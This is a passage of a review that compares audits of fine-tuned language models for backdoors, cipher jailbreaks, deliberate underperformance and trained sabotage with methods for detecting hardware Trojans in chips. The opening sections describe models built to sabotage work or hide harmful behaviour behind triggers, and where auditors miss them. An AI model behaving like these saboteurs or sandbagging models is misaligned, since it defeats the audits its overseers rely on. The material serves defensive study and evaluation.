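Some of the false alarms were reasonable. The model trained on proteins answered questions about weaponizing them that the base model had refused. The one trained to write insecure code for teaching also wrote insecure code when asked for an ordinary contact form. When the auditor asked the Kashmiri model in Kashmiri how to make a bomb, it replied with unusable, garbled text instead of refusing. Even the model trained on everyday instructions answered a lightly disguised request for ways to destroy property, which the base model decoded and refused.

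The trial labels a model by what its maker intended, but the auditor scores how dangerous the model is. Flagging an unsafe model from an honest customer therefore counts as a mistake, even though a provider might well want to know about the danger. Conversely, in the extract on the malicious insecure-code model, the auditor found security flaws in every coding scenario it tried but scored the model 8, which would be a miss under the threshold of 9 used for the all-tools setting.

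More tools made this worse in some settings, because a better-equipped auditor finds more weaknesses in harmless models. When the auditor could ask questions as well as read the training data, the detection rate fell from 23.1% to 20.3% at a 1% false positive rate. Reading only the training data gave a higher AUROC than using all the tools. *AuditBench*, a test set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, suggests that a tool can also produce accurate evidence without helping the AI agent that uses it.

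### Subtler triggers and later audits

Egler and colleagues expect their auditor to miss some subtler backdoors, including those triggered by what a text means rather than by a fixed string. They also expect that a training file could mislead the auditor. Their attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Results also depended on the auditor model. With the training data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, rarely raised false alarms but could not activate the attacks well enough to detect them. All three models are now old, so the trial may understate what an auditor could do today.

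Nobody seems to have repeated the whole trial with newer auditors. The closest test is in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), where several stronger models read training data and looked for signs of malicious intent. They reliably flagged the AOA and NOICE attacks but almost entirely missed a newer kind. The auditors only read the data, so the test doesn't show whether questioning the trained models would have helped.

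*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) similarly reports that detecting a different backdoor depended on knowing the trigger. Output tests without the trigger failed, but direct queries with it exposed the behavior.

A provider may be able to learn something about a fine-tuned model's behavior by asking the model, without reading the training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of one base model a known behavior each, including 100 with backdoors, and then trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own behavior. A tester attaches this adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and asks the model whether it does anything unusual.

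The team tried this on nine models that answer harmful requests in a cipher, much like the two in the earlier trial. Another model condensed the answers into five guesses about each model's behavior, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. The method identified seven of the nine models at least once in five runs. The 57.8% isn't comparable to the 56.2% from the full audits, because it measures correct guesses about models that were all malicious. In a separate test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to underperform, and in 15.8% of answers from models not trained to do so.

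The adapter's output also omitted the ciphers, although it showed that the models would comply with harmful requests. A provider could investigate on that basis but would still need the training data or some other search to find out how to activate the behavior.

Another audit suggests that a person should read the results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic while behaving mostly normally elsewhere. An automated agent then held about 2,100 test conversations with these models and two harmless ones. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, identified all five correctly within two hours by reading the worst-scoring conversations.

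The agent had caught the other two saboteurs in the act and almost always recorded this in its notes on the individual conversations. It lost that evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report, partly because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. In the trial by Egler and colleagues, pooling audits had the opposite effect, perhaps because the final auditor had only ten to review and could open the full transcript of each one.

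## Chip simulations: generating tests for rare triggers

Unlike Egler and colleagues' auditors, chip testers have no training data to search for clues about a trigger, but they often have a complete description of the intended circuit. Software can simulate that circuit, find conditions that rarely occur inside it, and generate inputs that produce them. The best of these methods activate more than 90% of the triggers that researchers insert in small circuits, but the share can fall below 60% on whole processors.

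### Hardware Trojans and factory tests

Chip companies rarely do all the work themselves. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) points out that an outside factory, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or a maker of design software could add a hardware Trojan to the circuit. The Trojan's payload might leak an encryption key, cause wrong results or disable the chip.

The adversary avoids discovery by making the trigger depend on conditions that are unlikely during testing but could occur during long use. One example Trojan in *MERO* activates only when three points in a circuit have the values a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. Another has a three-bit counter that advances each time a = 1 and b = 0, and it activates when the counter reaches a set number. A tester may have to produce those values eight times to see any effect.

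Factory tests look for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1. Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) software calculates inputs that would reveal each fault on a list of possible faults. These inputs aren't designed to produce the particular combination of rare conditions that an adversary chose. Until that combination occurs, the chip gives correct answers and passes. For this reason, according to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), random tests and production tests may never activate a Trojan. A provider's fixed harm categories are similarly limited because they also cover only known kinds of failure.

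Engineers can't add every possible Trojan to the list of faults because there are too many. The small benchmark circuit c880 has 451 gates, each of which performs one logical operation. If a trigger uses at most four points in the circuit and the payload changes one, there are about 10^9 possible triggers and 10^11 possible Trojans for c880.

### How testers measure coverage

A node is a point in the circuit that carries a 0 or a 1. A test vector is one complete set of values for the circuit's inputs. When the inputs are random, a rare node takes one of its two values less often than some threshold, such as 20% or 10% of the time. For example, a gate that outputs 1 only when all four of its inputs are 1 does so for one in 16 random combinations, about 6%.

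Trigger coverage is the share of Trojans that a set of test vectors activates. Trojan coverage is the share whose effect also reaches an output the tester can observe. Trojan coverage is lower because the rest of the circuit can block a wrong value. For example, if a gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, a wrong 1 on one input has no effect while the other input is 0.

A tester who has a trusted description of the circuit can recognize a payload without knowing what harm to expect. The tester runs the same test vector on the chip and in the simulation, and any difference in the outputs shows that something is wrong. There is no such description of a language model's correct answers.

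### How MERO works

MERO tries to make each rare node take its rare value many times, in the hope that the nodes in an unknown trigger will sometimes do so together. It has five steps:

1. Simulate the trusted circuit on 100,000 random vectors and list the rare nodes.
2. Count how many rare nodes each vector sets to their rare values, and rank the vectors from most to fewest.
3. Take the vectors in that order and flip one input bit at a time. Keep a flip if it increases the number of rare nodes at their rare values, counting only nodes that have not yet done this N times.
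4. Add the modified vector to the test set if it helps at least one of those nodes.
5. Stop when every rare node has taken its rare value at least N times.

The idea comes from N-detect testing, a defect-finding method in which at least N different vectors must detect each fault. Chakraborty and colleagues used N = 1,000 for most of their experiments, although coverage on two circuits had stopped improving by about N = 200.

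A short calculation shows why this works for some triggers and not others. Suppose a trigger has q nodes, which take their rare values with probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pq. If the first node is to take its rare value N times, the tester needs about N/p1 random vectors. *MERO* writes the actual number as c·N/p1, where c is at least 1 and depends on the test set. If the nodes are independent, each vector activates the trigger with probability p1·p2·…·pq. Multiplying this by the number of vectors gives the expected number of activations:

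S = c·N·p2·…·pq.

The table uses c = 1, N = 1,000 and a probability of 0.1 for every node, which means 10,000 vectors.

| Nodes in the trigger | Expected activations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 63% |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Each extra node makes activation ten times rarer, and the tester can compensate only by raising N, which lengthens the test proportionally. The formula is only approximate for real circuits, because nodes often share inputs, so their values are not independent, and because MERO favors vectors that set many rare nodes at once.

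### What MERO detected

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO on eight benchmark circuits with about 1,000 to 6,500 nodes each. They randomly generated 100,000 Trojans for each of five circuits and 10,000 for each of the other three, and discarded those that no input could activate. A node counted as rare if it took one of its two values at most 20% of the time. The table gives averages over the eight circuits.

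| Test vectors | Trigger coverage, two nodes | Trojan coverage, two nodes | Trigger coverage, four nodes | Trojan coverage, four nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard defect tests | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random vectors | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

The defect tests did badly on four-node triggers, but a large number of random vectors did quite well. MERO's main advantage over random testing was a shorter test, which used about 14,500 vectors on average, 85% fewer than the random set. The shorter length matters if a factory has to test every chip, although generating the vectors and checking the Trojans took an average of 13.5 hours per circuit on a 2009 computer.

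The averages also hide differences between circuits. On two of them, random vectors activated more of the four-node triggers than MERO did. MERO helped most on s15850, where it raised trigger coverage from 48.1% to 79.8%.

MERO also lost less coverage than random vectors when the Trojans included a counter. On three circuits with two-node triggers, MERO's average trigger coverage fell from 98.6% without a counter to 92.6% with a 32-state counter, while coverage with random vectors fell from 98.1% to 82.3%.

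Many Trojans activated without changing any visible output, so Chakraborty and colleagues tried keeping bit flips that made more nodes observable as well as those that set more rare nodes. On one small circuit, this raised Trojan coverage by 6.5%. Adding five observation points to the same circuit raised coverage by about 4%.

### Maximal clique sampling

*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) found that MERO often misses its target of N activations per node. MERO starts from random vectors and changes them one bit at a time, so it may never reach the rarest conditions. Vectors that meet the target can still miss triggers. In the circuit c5315, every rare node took its rare value at least 1,000 times, but the vectors activated only 50.6% of eight-node triggers.

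Lyu and Mishra instead look for rare conditions that are compatible, meaning one input can produce them together. They illustrate this with a circuit that has five inputs, x1 to x5, and four rare conditions.

| Rare condition | Inputs it requires |
|---|---|
| A = 0 | x1 = 0 and x4 = 0 |
| B = 1 | x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 |
| C = 1 | x3 = 0 and x4 = 0 |
| D = 0 | x3 and x4 differ, and x5 = 0 |

The vector 01000 produces the conditions on A, B and C together, so it activates any trigger made from some or all of them. C and D can't occur together, because C needs x3 and x4 to be equal and D needs them to differ. Any two of A, B and D can occur together, but all three can't, because A and B together force x3 and x4 to be 0.

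The largest compatible groups are therefore ABC, AD and BD. Three vectors, one for each group (01000, 01100 and 11010), together activate every trigger that an adversary could build from these four conditions.

Lyu and Mishra represent each rare condition as a point in a graph and connect the compatible pairs. The conditions of any trigger that can activate then form a clique, a set of points in which every pair is connected. A clique is maximal if no other condition is compatible with the whole group. Lyu and Mishra prove that one vector per maximal clique, leaving out groups such as ABD that no input can satisfy, activates every possible trigger made from the listed nodes. They also prove that no smaller test set can do this.

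A circuit may have far too many of these cliques to list. With n rare nodes, the number can reach about 3^(n/3), which is roughly 7 million for 43 nodes and 10^159 for 1,000.

Lyu and Mishra's program, TARMAC, therefore samples groups of rare conditions that can occur together. It picks one rare condition at random, then tries to add others in random order. A solver, a program that finds inputs satisfying a set of logical conditions, checks whether each addition is possible. When no more can be added, the solver supplies a vector that satisfies the whole group, and TARMAC starts again.

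With sampling, TARMAC is no longer guaranteed to activate every trigger. Sampling works well when the cliques are much larger than the trigger, because the trigger then belongs to many of them and TARMAC needs to find only one. An eight-node trigger is likely to belong to far more cliques if they average 200 nodes each than if they average 20.

Lyu and Mishra tested this on nine circuits, with 1,000 randomly chosen eight-node triggers in each. TARMAC used as many vectors as MERO on each circuit, from about 4,000 to 45,000 depending on the circuit. The random tests used 100,000 vectors, or a million for the memory controller and the processor.

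| Circuit | Rare nodes | Random trigger coverage | MERO trigger coverage | TARMAC trigger coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 43 | 0.3% | 38.2% | 100% |
| c5315 | 164 | 1.1% | 50.6% | 98.8% |
| c6288 | 169 | 18.9% | 76.6% | 95.0% |
| c7552 | 278 | 0% | 5.6% | 66.5% |
| s13207 | 604 | 0% | 1.9% | 94.4% |
| s15850 | 649 | 0% | 3.0% | 88.7% |
| s35932 | 1,152 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory controller | 1,306 | 0% | 0% | 98.6% |
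| MIPS processor | 906 | 0% | 0.2% | 95.6% |
| Average | 586 | 13.4% | 30.7% | 93.1% |

MERO's average is much lower here than the 93.5% in its original experiments, but the triggers are much harder. They have eight nodes instead of four, and the cutoff for a rare value is 10% instead of 20% (0.5% in the memory controller and the processor). The formula predicts a steep drop under those conditions.

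TARMAC's vectors are also more efficient. On c2670, a single vector activated 51.4% of the triggers, more than all 6,820 of MERO's vectors did.

Lyu and Mishra also tried nine Trojans from TrustHub, a public collection. They generated the vectors from the clean designs alone and detected eight of the Trojans. One of the eight had a trigger with 14 nodes, five of which were not rare. The vectors set the rare nodes to their required values, and the other five took theirs often enough by chance.

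### Later methods and larger chips

*DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to find large groups of compatible rare nodes. An agent adds one node at a time, and its reward is the square of the group's size, so it learns to favor nodes that allow more to be added later. On four circuits, the resulting test vectors activated an average of 95.75% of four-node triggers, compared with 83.5% for TARMAC and 10% for a commercial defect-testing tool.

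Gohil and colleagues also report using an average of 169 times fewer vectors than earlier methods. That average depends heavily on two of the seven circuits, where the reduction was more than 500-fold. On the other five, it ranged from almost nothing to about fivefold. On a MIPS processor, their method activated 97% of triggers with 1,304 vectors, while TARMAC activated 100% with 25,000.

Jayasena and Mishra, in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, use the ATPG software that factories already have. To get a vector that sets a node to 1, they run the software to find a test for a fault that holds the node at 0, because only a vector that should make the node 1 can reveal that fault. They then add constraints to get more vectors for the same node, as in N-detect testing, or to target a whole clique at once.

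On seven small circuits, with triggers of one to six nodes, the clique version detected every sampled Trojan, and TARMAC detected 72.8%. Larger designs were much harder:

| Design | Signals | Trojans that the clique version detected | Time to generate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption circuit | 90,956 | 91.2% | 2.9 days |
| Digital signature circuit | 107,925 | 82.3% | 3.5 days |
| RISCY processor | 352,968 | 59.1% | 5.4 days |
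| RISCV-UE processor | 497,843 | 54.8% | 6.3 days |

TARMAC could not run on any of these four designs. The clique version ran only when limited to the rarest 130 signals, although RISCV-UE has more than 19,000 rare signals. High coverage on a circuit with a few thousand gates is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a modern processor.

Rankings of methods within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons of figures from different papers. Jayasena and Mishra report average Trojan coverage of 29.8% for MERO, while Chakraborty and colleagues report 82.8% for four-node triggers with the same rareness threshold. It isn't obvious why the results differ so much.

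Access to the chip's internal state can matter more than the choice of method. Many chips have a scan chain, extra wiring that lets a tester set and read the internal memory directly. Jayasena and Mishra tested ten AES circuits with Trojans in rare branches, parts of the design that operate only under unusual conditions. With scan chains, their N-detect version reached every rare branch within 11 seconds per circuit. Without them, it ran for at least four hours on each circuit and reached 20% to 100% of the branches.

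Designers can also make testing easier by changing the circuit. *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023) finds that both MERO and clique-based tests are faster and have higher coverage when a design has fewer rare signals.

### Testing a processor without its design

Someone who buys a finished processor usually has no description of its circuit, so none of the methods above will work directly. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with an open design for a different processor that follows the same instruction set, the list of commands that software can give the processor. It simulates ordinary programs on that design to find internal signals that are rarely active, then traces each one back to an event that makes sense for any processor of that type, such as an attempt to read memory from a misaligned address.

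A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes a short program to cause each event. If the program fails to run or doesn't cause the event, the model receives the errors and tries again. The finished programs then run on the purchased processor.

The team tried this on two processors whose designs are public, but generated the programs without using those designs. With a rareness threshold of 5%, the programs caused 253 of 304 rare events (83%) on the processor with the same instruction set. They caused 86 of 101 (85%) on the processor with a similar instruction set, after the language model translated the instructions.

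In these figures, each rare event counts as a complete trigger. A Trojan that needs several events would be harder to activate. When Hasan and colleagues combined events, coverage ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the processor. They expect lower coverage if the purchased chip has features that the reference design lacks.

### What the simulations assume

Most of these methods need a trusted description of the circuit. If an adversary altered the description before the tester received it, the simulation would contain the same Trojan as the chip, and their outputs would match. The description also leaves out some detail. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* states that existing methods are poor at modeling malicious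 behavior inside a cell.

The methods also assume that the trigger uses nodes on the tester's list of rare ones. Raising the rareness threshold adds nodes to the list, which makes it less likely to miss ones the adversary used but slows test generation. Jayasena and Mishra note that some Trojans use a circuit that generates changing bit patterns, and its signals need not be rare. A tester would have to suspect this and add those signals by hand.

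Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, do not use the list. They assume only that the trigger depends on a few of the chip's input bits, then construct vectors that together include every possible pattern on every group of that many bits. For a chip with 128 input bits, 11 vectors cover all 32,512 patterns across pairs of bits, and 17,544 vectors cover all 366 trillion patterns across groups of eight.

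In simulations of an AES encryption circuit, the 17,544 vectors activated every eight-bit trigger the team tried, each at least 43 times. In direct comparisons, the same number of random vectors activated the Trojans about as often, but random vectors aren't guaranteed to cover every pattern. A set of 11 random vectors that the team checked missed about 5% of the two-bit patterns. The constructed vectors are guaranteed to cover patterns of up to eight bits, but this guarantee doesn't apply to triggers that depend on the circuit's internal state.

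Nearly all the coverage figures come from Trojans that researchers inserted themselves. Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024), in *The Seeker's Dilemma*, object that existing benchmarks disclose each Trojan's size and location, which lets researchers tune a detector until it does well. A real tester doesn't know whether the chip has a Trojan at all. Sarihi and colleagues built a benchmark that mixes clean and altered circuits, and they score a detector as

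(1 − FP) / (1/α + FN),

where FP is the false positive rate, FN is the share of Trojans missed, and α is how many times worse the user considers a miss than a false alarm.

Tests that compare a chip with a trusted simulation should rarely raise false alarms, so misses are the greater concern. The coverage figures don't measure how likely a miss is in practice. TARMAC's 93.1%, for example, is an average over triggers picked at random from the tester's list of rare nodes, and an adversary has no reason to choose triggers that way.

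## Chip measurements: fingerprints that need no trigger

A hardware Trojan draws power, slows the signals it connects to and takes up area even when no test vector activates it, so a tester can look for it without knowing its trigger. The main difficulty is that genuine chips also differ from one another, and a small Trojan may change a chip less than normal manufacturing variation does.

### What a dormant Trojan changes

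*HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a University of New Mexico (UNM) lecture, separates a chip's static power from its dynamic power. Static power comes from current that leaks through every gate, even when no signal is changing, so it depends on the number of gates. Dynamic power comes from gates switching between 0 and 1 and rises with clock speed and the amount of switching. A Trojan's gates add leakage whenever the chip is on. Some may also switch when the trigger's input signals change, even if the full trigger condition never occurs.

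A Trojan also affects timing. Deyati, Chatterjee and Muldrey explain in *Trojan Detection in Digital Systems Using Current Sensing of Pulse Propagation* that connecting a Trojan's input to a wire increases the wire's capacitive load, the amount of charge it takes to change the wire's value, so the signal on that wire changes slightly later. If the payload alters a signal, the adversary also has to put a gate in that signal's path, which adds more delay.

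A fingerprint is a statistical description of measurements like these taken from genuine chips. A chip that doesn't fit the description is suspect, even if all its outputs are correct.

### How fingerprinting began

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, adapted the idea from code-breaking, where attackers work out a chip's secret key from its power use or emissions. (IC stands for integrated circuit.) Their procedure has four steps:

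1. Take a few chips from a batch, run a set of test inputs on them, and record a side channel such as power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
2. Model the noise, meaning how much these measurements normally vary.
3. Take the same chips apart, layer by layer, and compare them with the original design to confirm that they are genuine.
4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips and use statistical tests to see whether any of them differ from the fingerprint by more than the noise would explain.

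The measurements come before the inspection because the inspection destroys the chips it examines. Inspection alone would not show whether the remaining chips had been altered, since an adversary may have altered only part of the batch.

A tester can reduce noise from the measuring equipment by averaging repeated measurements. Averaging doesn't remove real differences between the chips, so Agrawal and colleagues used Karhunen-Loève expansion, which finds the patterns in which genuine chips' power traces vary and ranks them by how large the variation is. A Trojan that barely changes total power can still be visible in a pattern where genuine chips hardly vary.

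The team tested this on simulated circuits for AES and RSA encryption. According to the UNM lecture, the Trojans had triggers based on counters or comparators (circuits that check whether two values match) and took up 0.01% to 10% of the chip. The simulated chips varied by up to ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%. Agrawal and colleagues report that they could detect Trojans roughly 0.01% to 0.1% the size of the main circuit.

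That is impressive for a small circuit, but 0.01% of a chip with 100 million transistors is 10,000 transistors. The four-node triggers in the previous section need only a few gates, and a simple gate has about four transistors. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that finding smaller Trojans in chips of that size would require engineers to design the chips differently.

### Process variation

Process variation is the normal manufacturing difference between chips of the same design. It affects, for example, the threshold voltage at which each transistor switches on, and so the chip's speed and current. *Self-Referencing* (Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three components: one shifts a whole chip relative to others, one shifts neighboring parts of a chip together, and one varies randomly from transistor to transistor.

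The differences can be very large. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra (2016), in *MERS*, cite a 20-fold variation in leakage power and a 30% variation in delay for chips made with 180-nanometer technology, an old generation. (The number refers loosely to the size of the features on the chip, and smaller numbers mean newer technology.)

Process variation determines the smallest Trojan a tester can detect. For a simple measurement of current, Du and colleagues define sensitivity as

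(current with the Trojan − normal current) / (current of a varied genuine chip − normal current).

Suppose a circuit normally draws 100 milliamps, genuine chips range from 95 to 105, and a Trojan adds 0.1. The sensitivity is 0.1/5, or 0.02. If the tester flags only chips above 105 milliamps, nearly all the altered chips will pass. A limit low enough to catch most of them would also flag a large share of the genuine ones. A more precise meter wouldn't help, because the chips themselves draw different amounts of current.

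### Measuring many paths

Jin and Makris (2008), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, took thousands of delay measurements of individual paths instead of one measurement of the whole chip. A Trojan that is tiny compared with the chip may still add noticeably to the delay of one path.

Jin and Makris simulated a circuit for DES, an older encryption method. With 163 test vectors and 64 outputs, they obtained 10,432 delays for each chip. For each output, they used principal component analysis to reduce the 163 delays to the three combinations that best captured the variation between chips. Each chip became one point in each of 64 three-dimensional spaces. In each space, they enclosed the genuine chips' points in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. They treated a chip as suspect if its point was far outside the hull in any space.

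The experiment used 990 genuine chips and 200 chips with each of four Trojans, all with delays varying by up to ±7.5%. Three of the Trojans were identical comparators in different places, each about 0.13% of the circuit's area. The method detected all 600 chips that contained one. The fourth Trojan was a counter that took up 0.76% of the area, but the method detected only 36% of the chips that contained it. The comparators inserted a gate into a signal's path, whereas the counter only added load to the wire that drove it.

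Jin and Makris do not give a false positive rate. They built the hulls around all 990 genuine chips, so none of those chips could fall outside. A fair test would need genuine chips that were not used to build the hulls.

UNM's lecture describes another way to reduce the effect of random variation, which is to average each path's delay over many chips and compare the averages with a simulation. Random differences tend to cancel out, while a Trojan adds the same kind of delay on every chip that contains it. This should work best if most of the chips contain the Trojan, because a few altered ones would barely change the average.

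### Comparing regions of the same chip

Du and colleagues use one part of a chip as a reference for another. In their introductory example, a small arithmetic unit has an adder, a subtractor, a multiplier and a shifter. The tester chooses inputs that make one region work while the others stay mostly idle, measures the current, and repeats this for each region. For regions i and j, with currents I_i and I_j, the tester then calculates

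S_ij = (I_i − I_j) / I_i.

Suppose the adder draws 10 milliamps and the subtractor 8, which gives 0.20. On a genuine chip where every current is 20% higher, they draw 12 and 9.6, and the result is still 0.20. If a Trojan in the subtractor raises its current from 8 to 8.4 milliamps, the result falls to 0.16. A tester who measured only the subtractor's current would not find 8.4 suspicious, since the subtractor in a genuine chip can draw 9.6.

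Variation that affects the whole chip cancels out in this calculation. Random variation between transistors mostly averages out if enough gates switch, and Du and colleagues found that about 50 gates were enough. Variation between regions is harder to remove, but adjacent regions tend to vary together, so comparing neighbors reduces it. The tester compares every pair of regions, adds up the squared differences from the normal values, and flags the chip if the total exceeds a limit.

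In simulations, the team put a Trojan smaller than 0.01% of the total area into a 32-bit arithmetic unit and into a digital filter. Threshold voltages varied by up to 20%. The method caught 94.1% of the altered arithmetic units at a false positive rate of 0.9%, and 93.4% of the altered filters at a false positive rate of 2.3%.

Du and colleagues also tested the method on ten real FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can configure after manufacture. They configured each one as a simple processor and added a Trojan, about 0.08% of the total area, to two of them. The method identified both and located the Trojan in the subtractor. The experiment is a weak test of false alarms because the team used all eight Trojan-free chips to set the limit and then tested two of them.

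### MERS

A tester can also choose inputs that make a Trojan more active. Huang and colleagues designed MERS to increase the switching inside an unknown Trojan relative to the rest of the circuit:

relative switching = extra switching caused by the Trojan / total switching in the genuine circuit.

MERS adapts MERO's bit-flipping method to pairs of consecutive vectors, because dynamic power depends on changes from one input to the next. It continues until each rare node has switched from its usual value to its rare one at least 1,000 times. The full trigger condition doesn't have to occur, because gates inside the Trojan can switch when only some of its inputs take their rare values.

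These vectors also increase switching in the rest of the circuit. On the benchmark circuit c2670, total switching was 25% higher than with random vectors. The team therefore tried two ways of reordering the finished test set. One puts similar vectors next to each other, so that fewer signals change between them. The other simulates each possible next vector and chooses the one with the highest score, which is five times the number of rare switches minus the total number of switches.

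Huang and colleagues tested all three versions on eight benchmark circuits, with 1,000 randomly chosen Trojans of each trigger size in each circuit. They define side-channel sensitivity as the highest relative switching a Trojan reaches during the test. The table shows the average change in sensitivity compared with 10,000 random vectors and with MERO.

| Test set | Four-node triggers, against random | Four-node triggers, against MERO | Eight-node triggers, against random | Eight-node triggers, against MERO |
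|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERS, original order | +10.4% | −24.0% | +18.9% | −12.4% |
| MERS, similar vectors together | +138.4% | +52.6% | +107.5% | +40.8% |
| MERS, reordered by simulation | +152.3% | +62.0% | +96.6% | +38.5% |

Reordering accounts for most of the gain. Without it, MERS does worse than MERO, which does not try to increase switching. One circuit, c3540, also raises the averages considerably. With eight-node triggers and similar vectors placed together, sensitivity rose by 349% on c3540, while the median gain over the eight circuits was about 53%.

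These figures measure signal strength, not detection rates. The simulation counted switches instead of measuring current, so it did not include process variation. With eight-node triggers and reordering by simulation, the average sensitivity ranged from 0.7% to 10%, depending on the circuit. Whether a tester could detect a 0.7% change would depend on how well another method, such as comparing regions, removed the process variation.

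The circuits were also small, with at most 6,500 nodes. Huang and colleagues write that in a chip with a billion transistors, a Trojan of a few gates might add billionths of an amp or less to a current of tens of amps, too little for even the best instruments to realistically detect. In *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, Huang, Bhunia and Mishra (2018) therefore divide large designs into regions and generate tests for each separately.

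### Power measurements on real chips

In 2010, Aarestad and colleagues ran an experiment on 45 real chips made with 65-nanometer technology, which the UNM lecture describes in detail. Cells on each chip could draw a small extra current at any of 4,000 locations to imitate a Trojan's leakage. On each chip, the team tried nine locations and ten current levels, from about 8 to 62 millionths of an amp.

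They measured the leakage current at four power connections and plotted the currents against each other in pairs. Points for genuine chips fell near a line, because a chip that leaks more at one connection usually leaks more at the others. A Trojan close to one connection disrupted this relationship. Calibration circuits built into the chips corrected for differences in the resistance of the power wiring, which let the team detect more of the imitation Trojans.

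More recent work uses machine learning to recognize a Trojan's effect on power. Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, converted power measurements into frequencies and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to classify them. They used public measurements of eight Trojans, all designed to leak the key from an AES encryption circuit. On average, the network classified 89.56% of measurements correctly when the Trojans were dormant and 92.31% when they were active. Guessing would give about 50%.

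Accuracy for dormant Trojans ranged from 77.3% to 100%. The easiest to detect included those whose circuitry switches with the chip's clock even before the trigger occurs.

Results would probably be worse in a factory, for two reasons. First, Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each Trojan, using examples of that Trojan. A tester looking for an unknown Trojan would have no such examples, and the study did not test whether a network trained on one Trojan could detect another. Second, the measurements for each Trojan came from a single FPGA, so they included no differences between chips. When Senevirathne and Rezaei added artificial variation to the test data, average accuracy for dormant Trojans fell to 86.94% at 10% noise and 80.42% at 20%.

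The average accuracy of 89.56% means that about 10% of results are wrong. If the error rate is the same for genuine and altered chips, a tester who measured each chip once would wrongly flag about one genuine chip in ten.

### Photographing the chip

Testers can avoid electrical noise by photographing the circuit. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* for chips from four generations of technology, the smallest at 28 nanometers. They removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the design files.

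The red team introduced changes, and the blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could alter the finished chips, so the red team changed the design files instead, and the comparison still had to find mismatches between design and chip. For each chip, the red team made ten changes. Four left the chip with a logic cell where the design showed only filler, and the other six left it with a cell of a different type from the one in the design.

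| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Time to run the software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

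The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single speck or hair could cover a whole row.

The false alarms were only about 0.015% of all cells, but every chip had some, so the software alone was not enough to tell whether a chip was genuine. On the 28-nanometer chip, it flagged 367 cells, of which seven were real changes. A person could look at 367 images in a day, so checking one chip by hand is manageable.

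Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images. They combined many pictures of each cell type to reduce noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections between a chip's layers. Their method found every change on all four chips and gave fewer false alarms on three of them. It did worse on the 65-nanometer chip, where the software often mistook bright spots in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions look alike in these images, and they recommend that designers of high-security chips avoid them.

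This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so a company can't use it on chips it intends to sell, but it can use it to check the few reference chips that fingerprinting requires.

### What each method requires

Logic tests work well despite process variation because they check the chip's outputs, not how much current it draws. They can detect a Trojan of only a few gates, but they have to activate it and carry its effect to an output that can be observed. Fingerprints don't require either step, and larger Trojans are usually easier to measure, although position matters too. *Temperature Tracking* (Forte, Bao and Srivastava, 2013) describes the two approaches as complementary, with logic tests covering small Trojans and side channels covering large ones.

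| Method | Does the Trojan have to activate? | Main cause of errors | What the tester compares the chip with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic tests | Yes | Triggers that the tests never reach | Trusted design |
| Fingerprints | No | Process variation | Genuine chips or a trusted simulation |
| Imaging | No | Poor images and similar-looking cells | Trusted design file |

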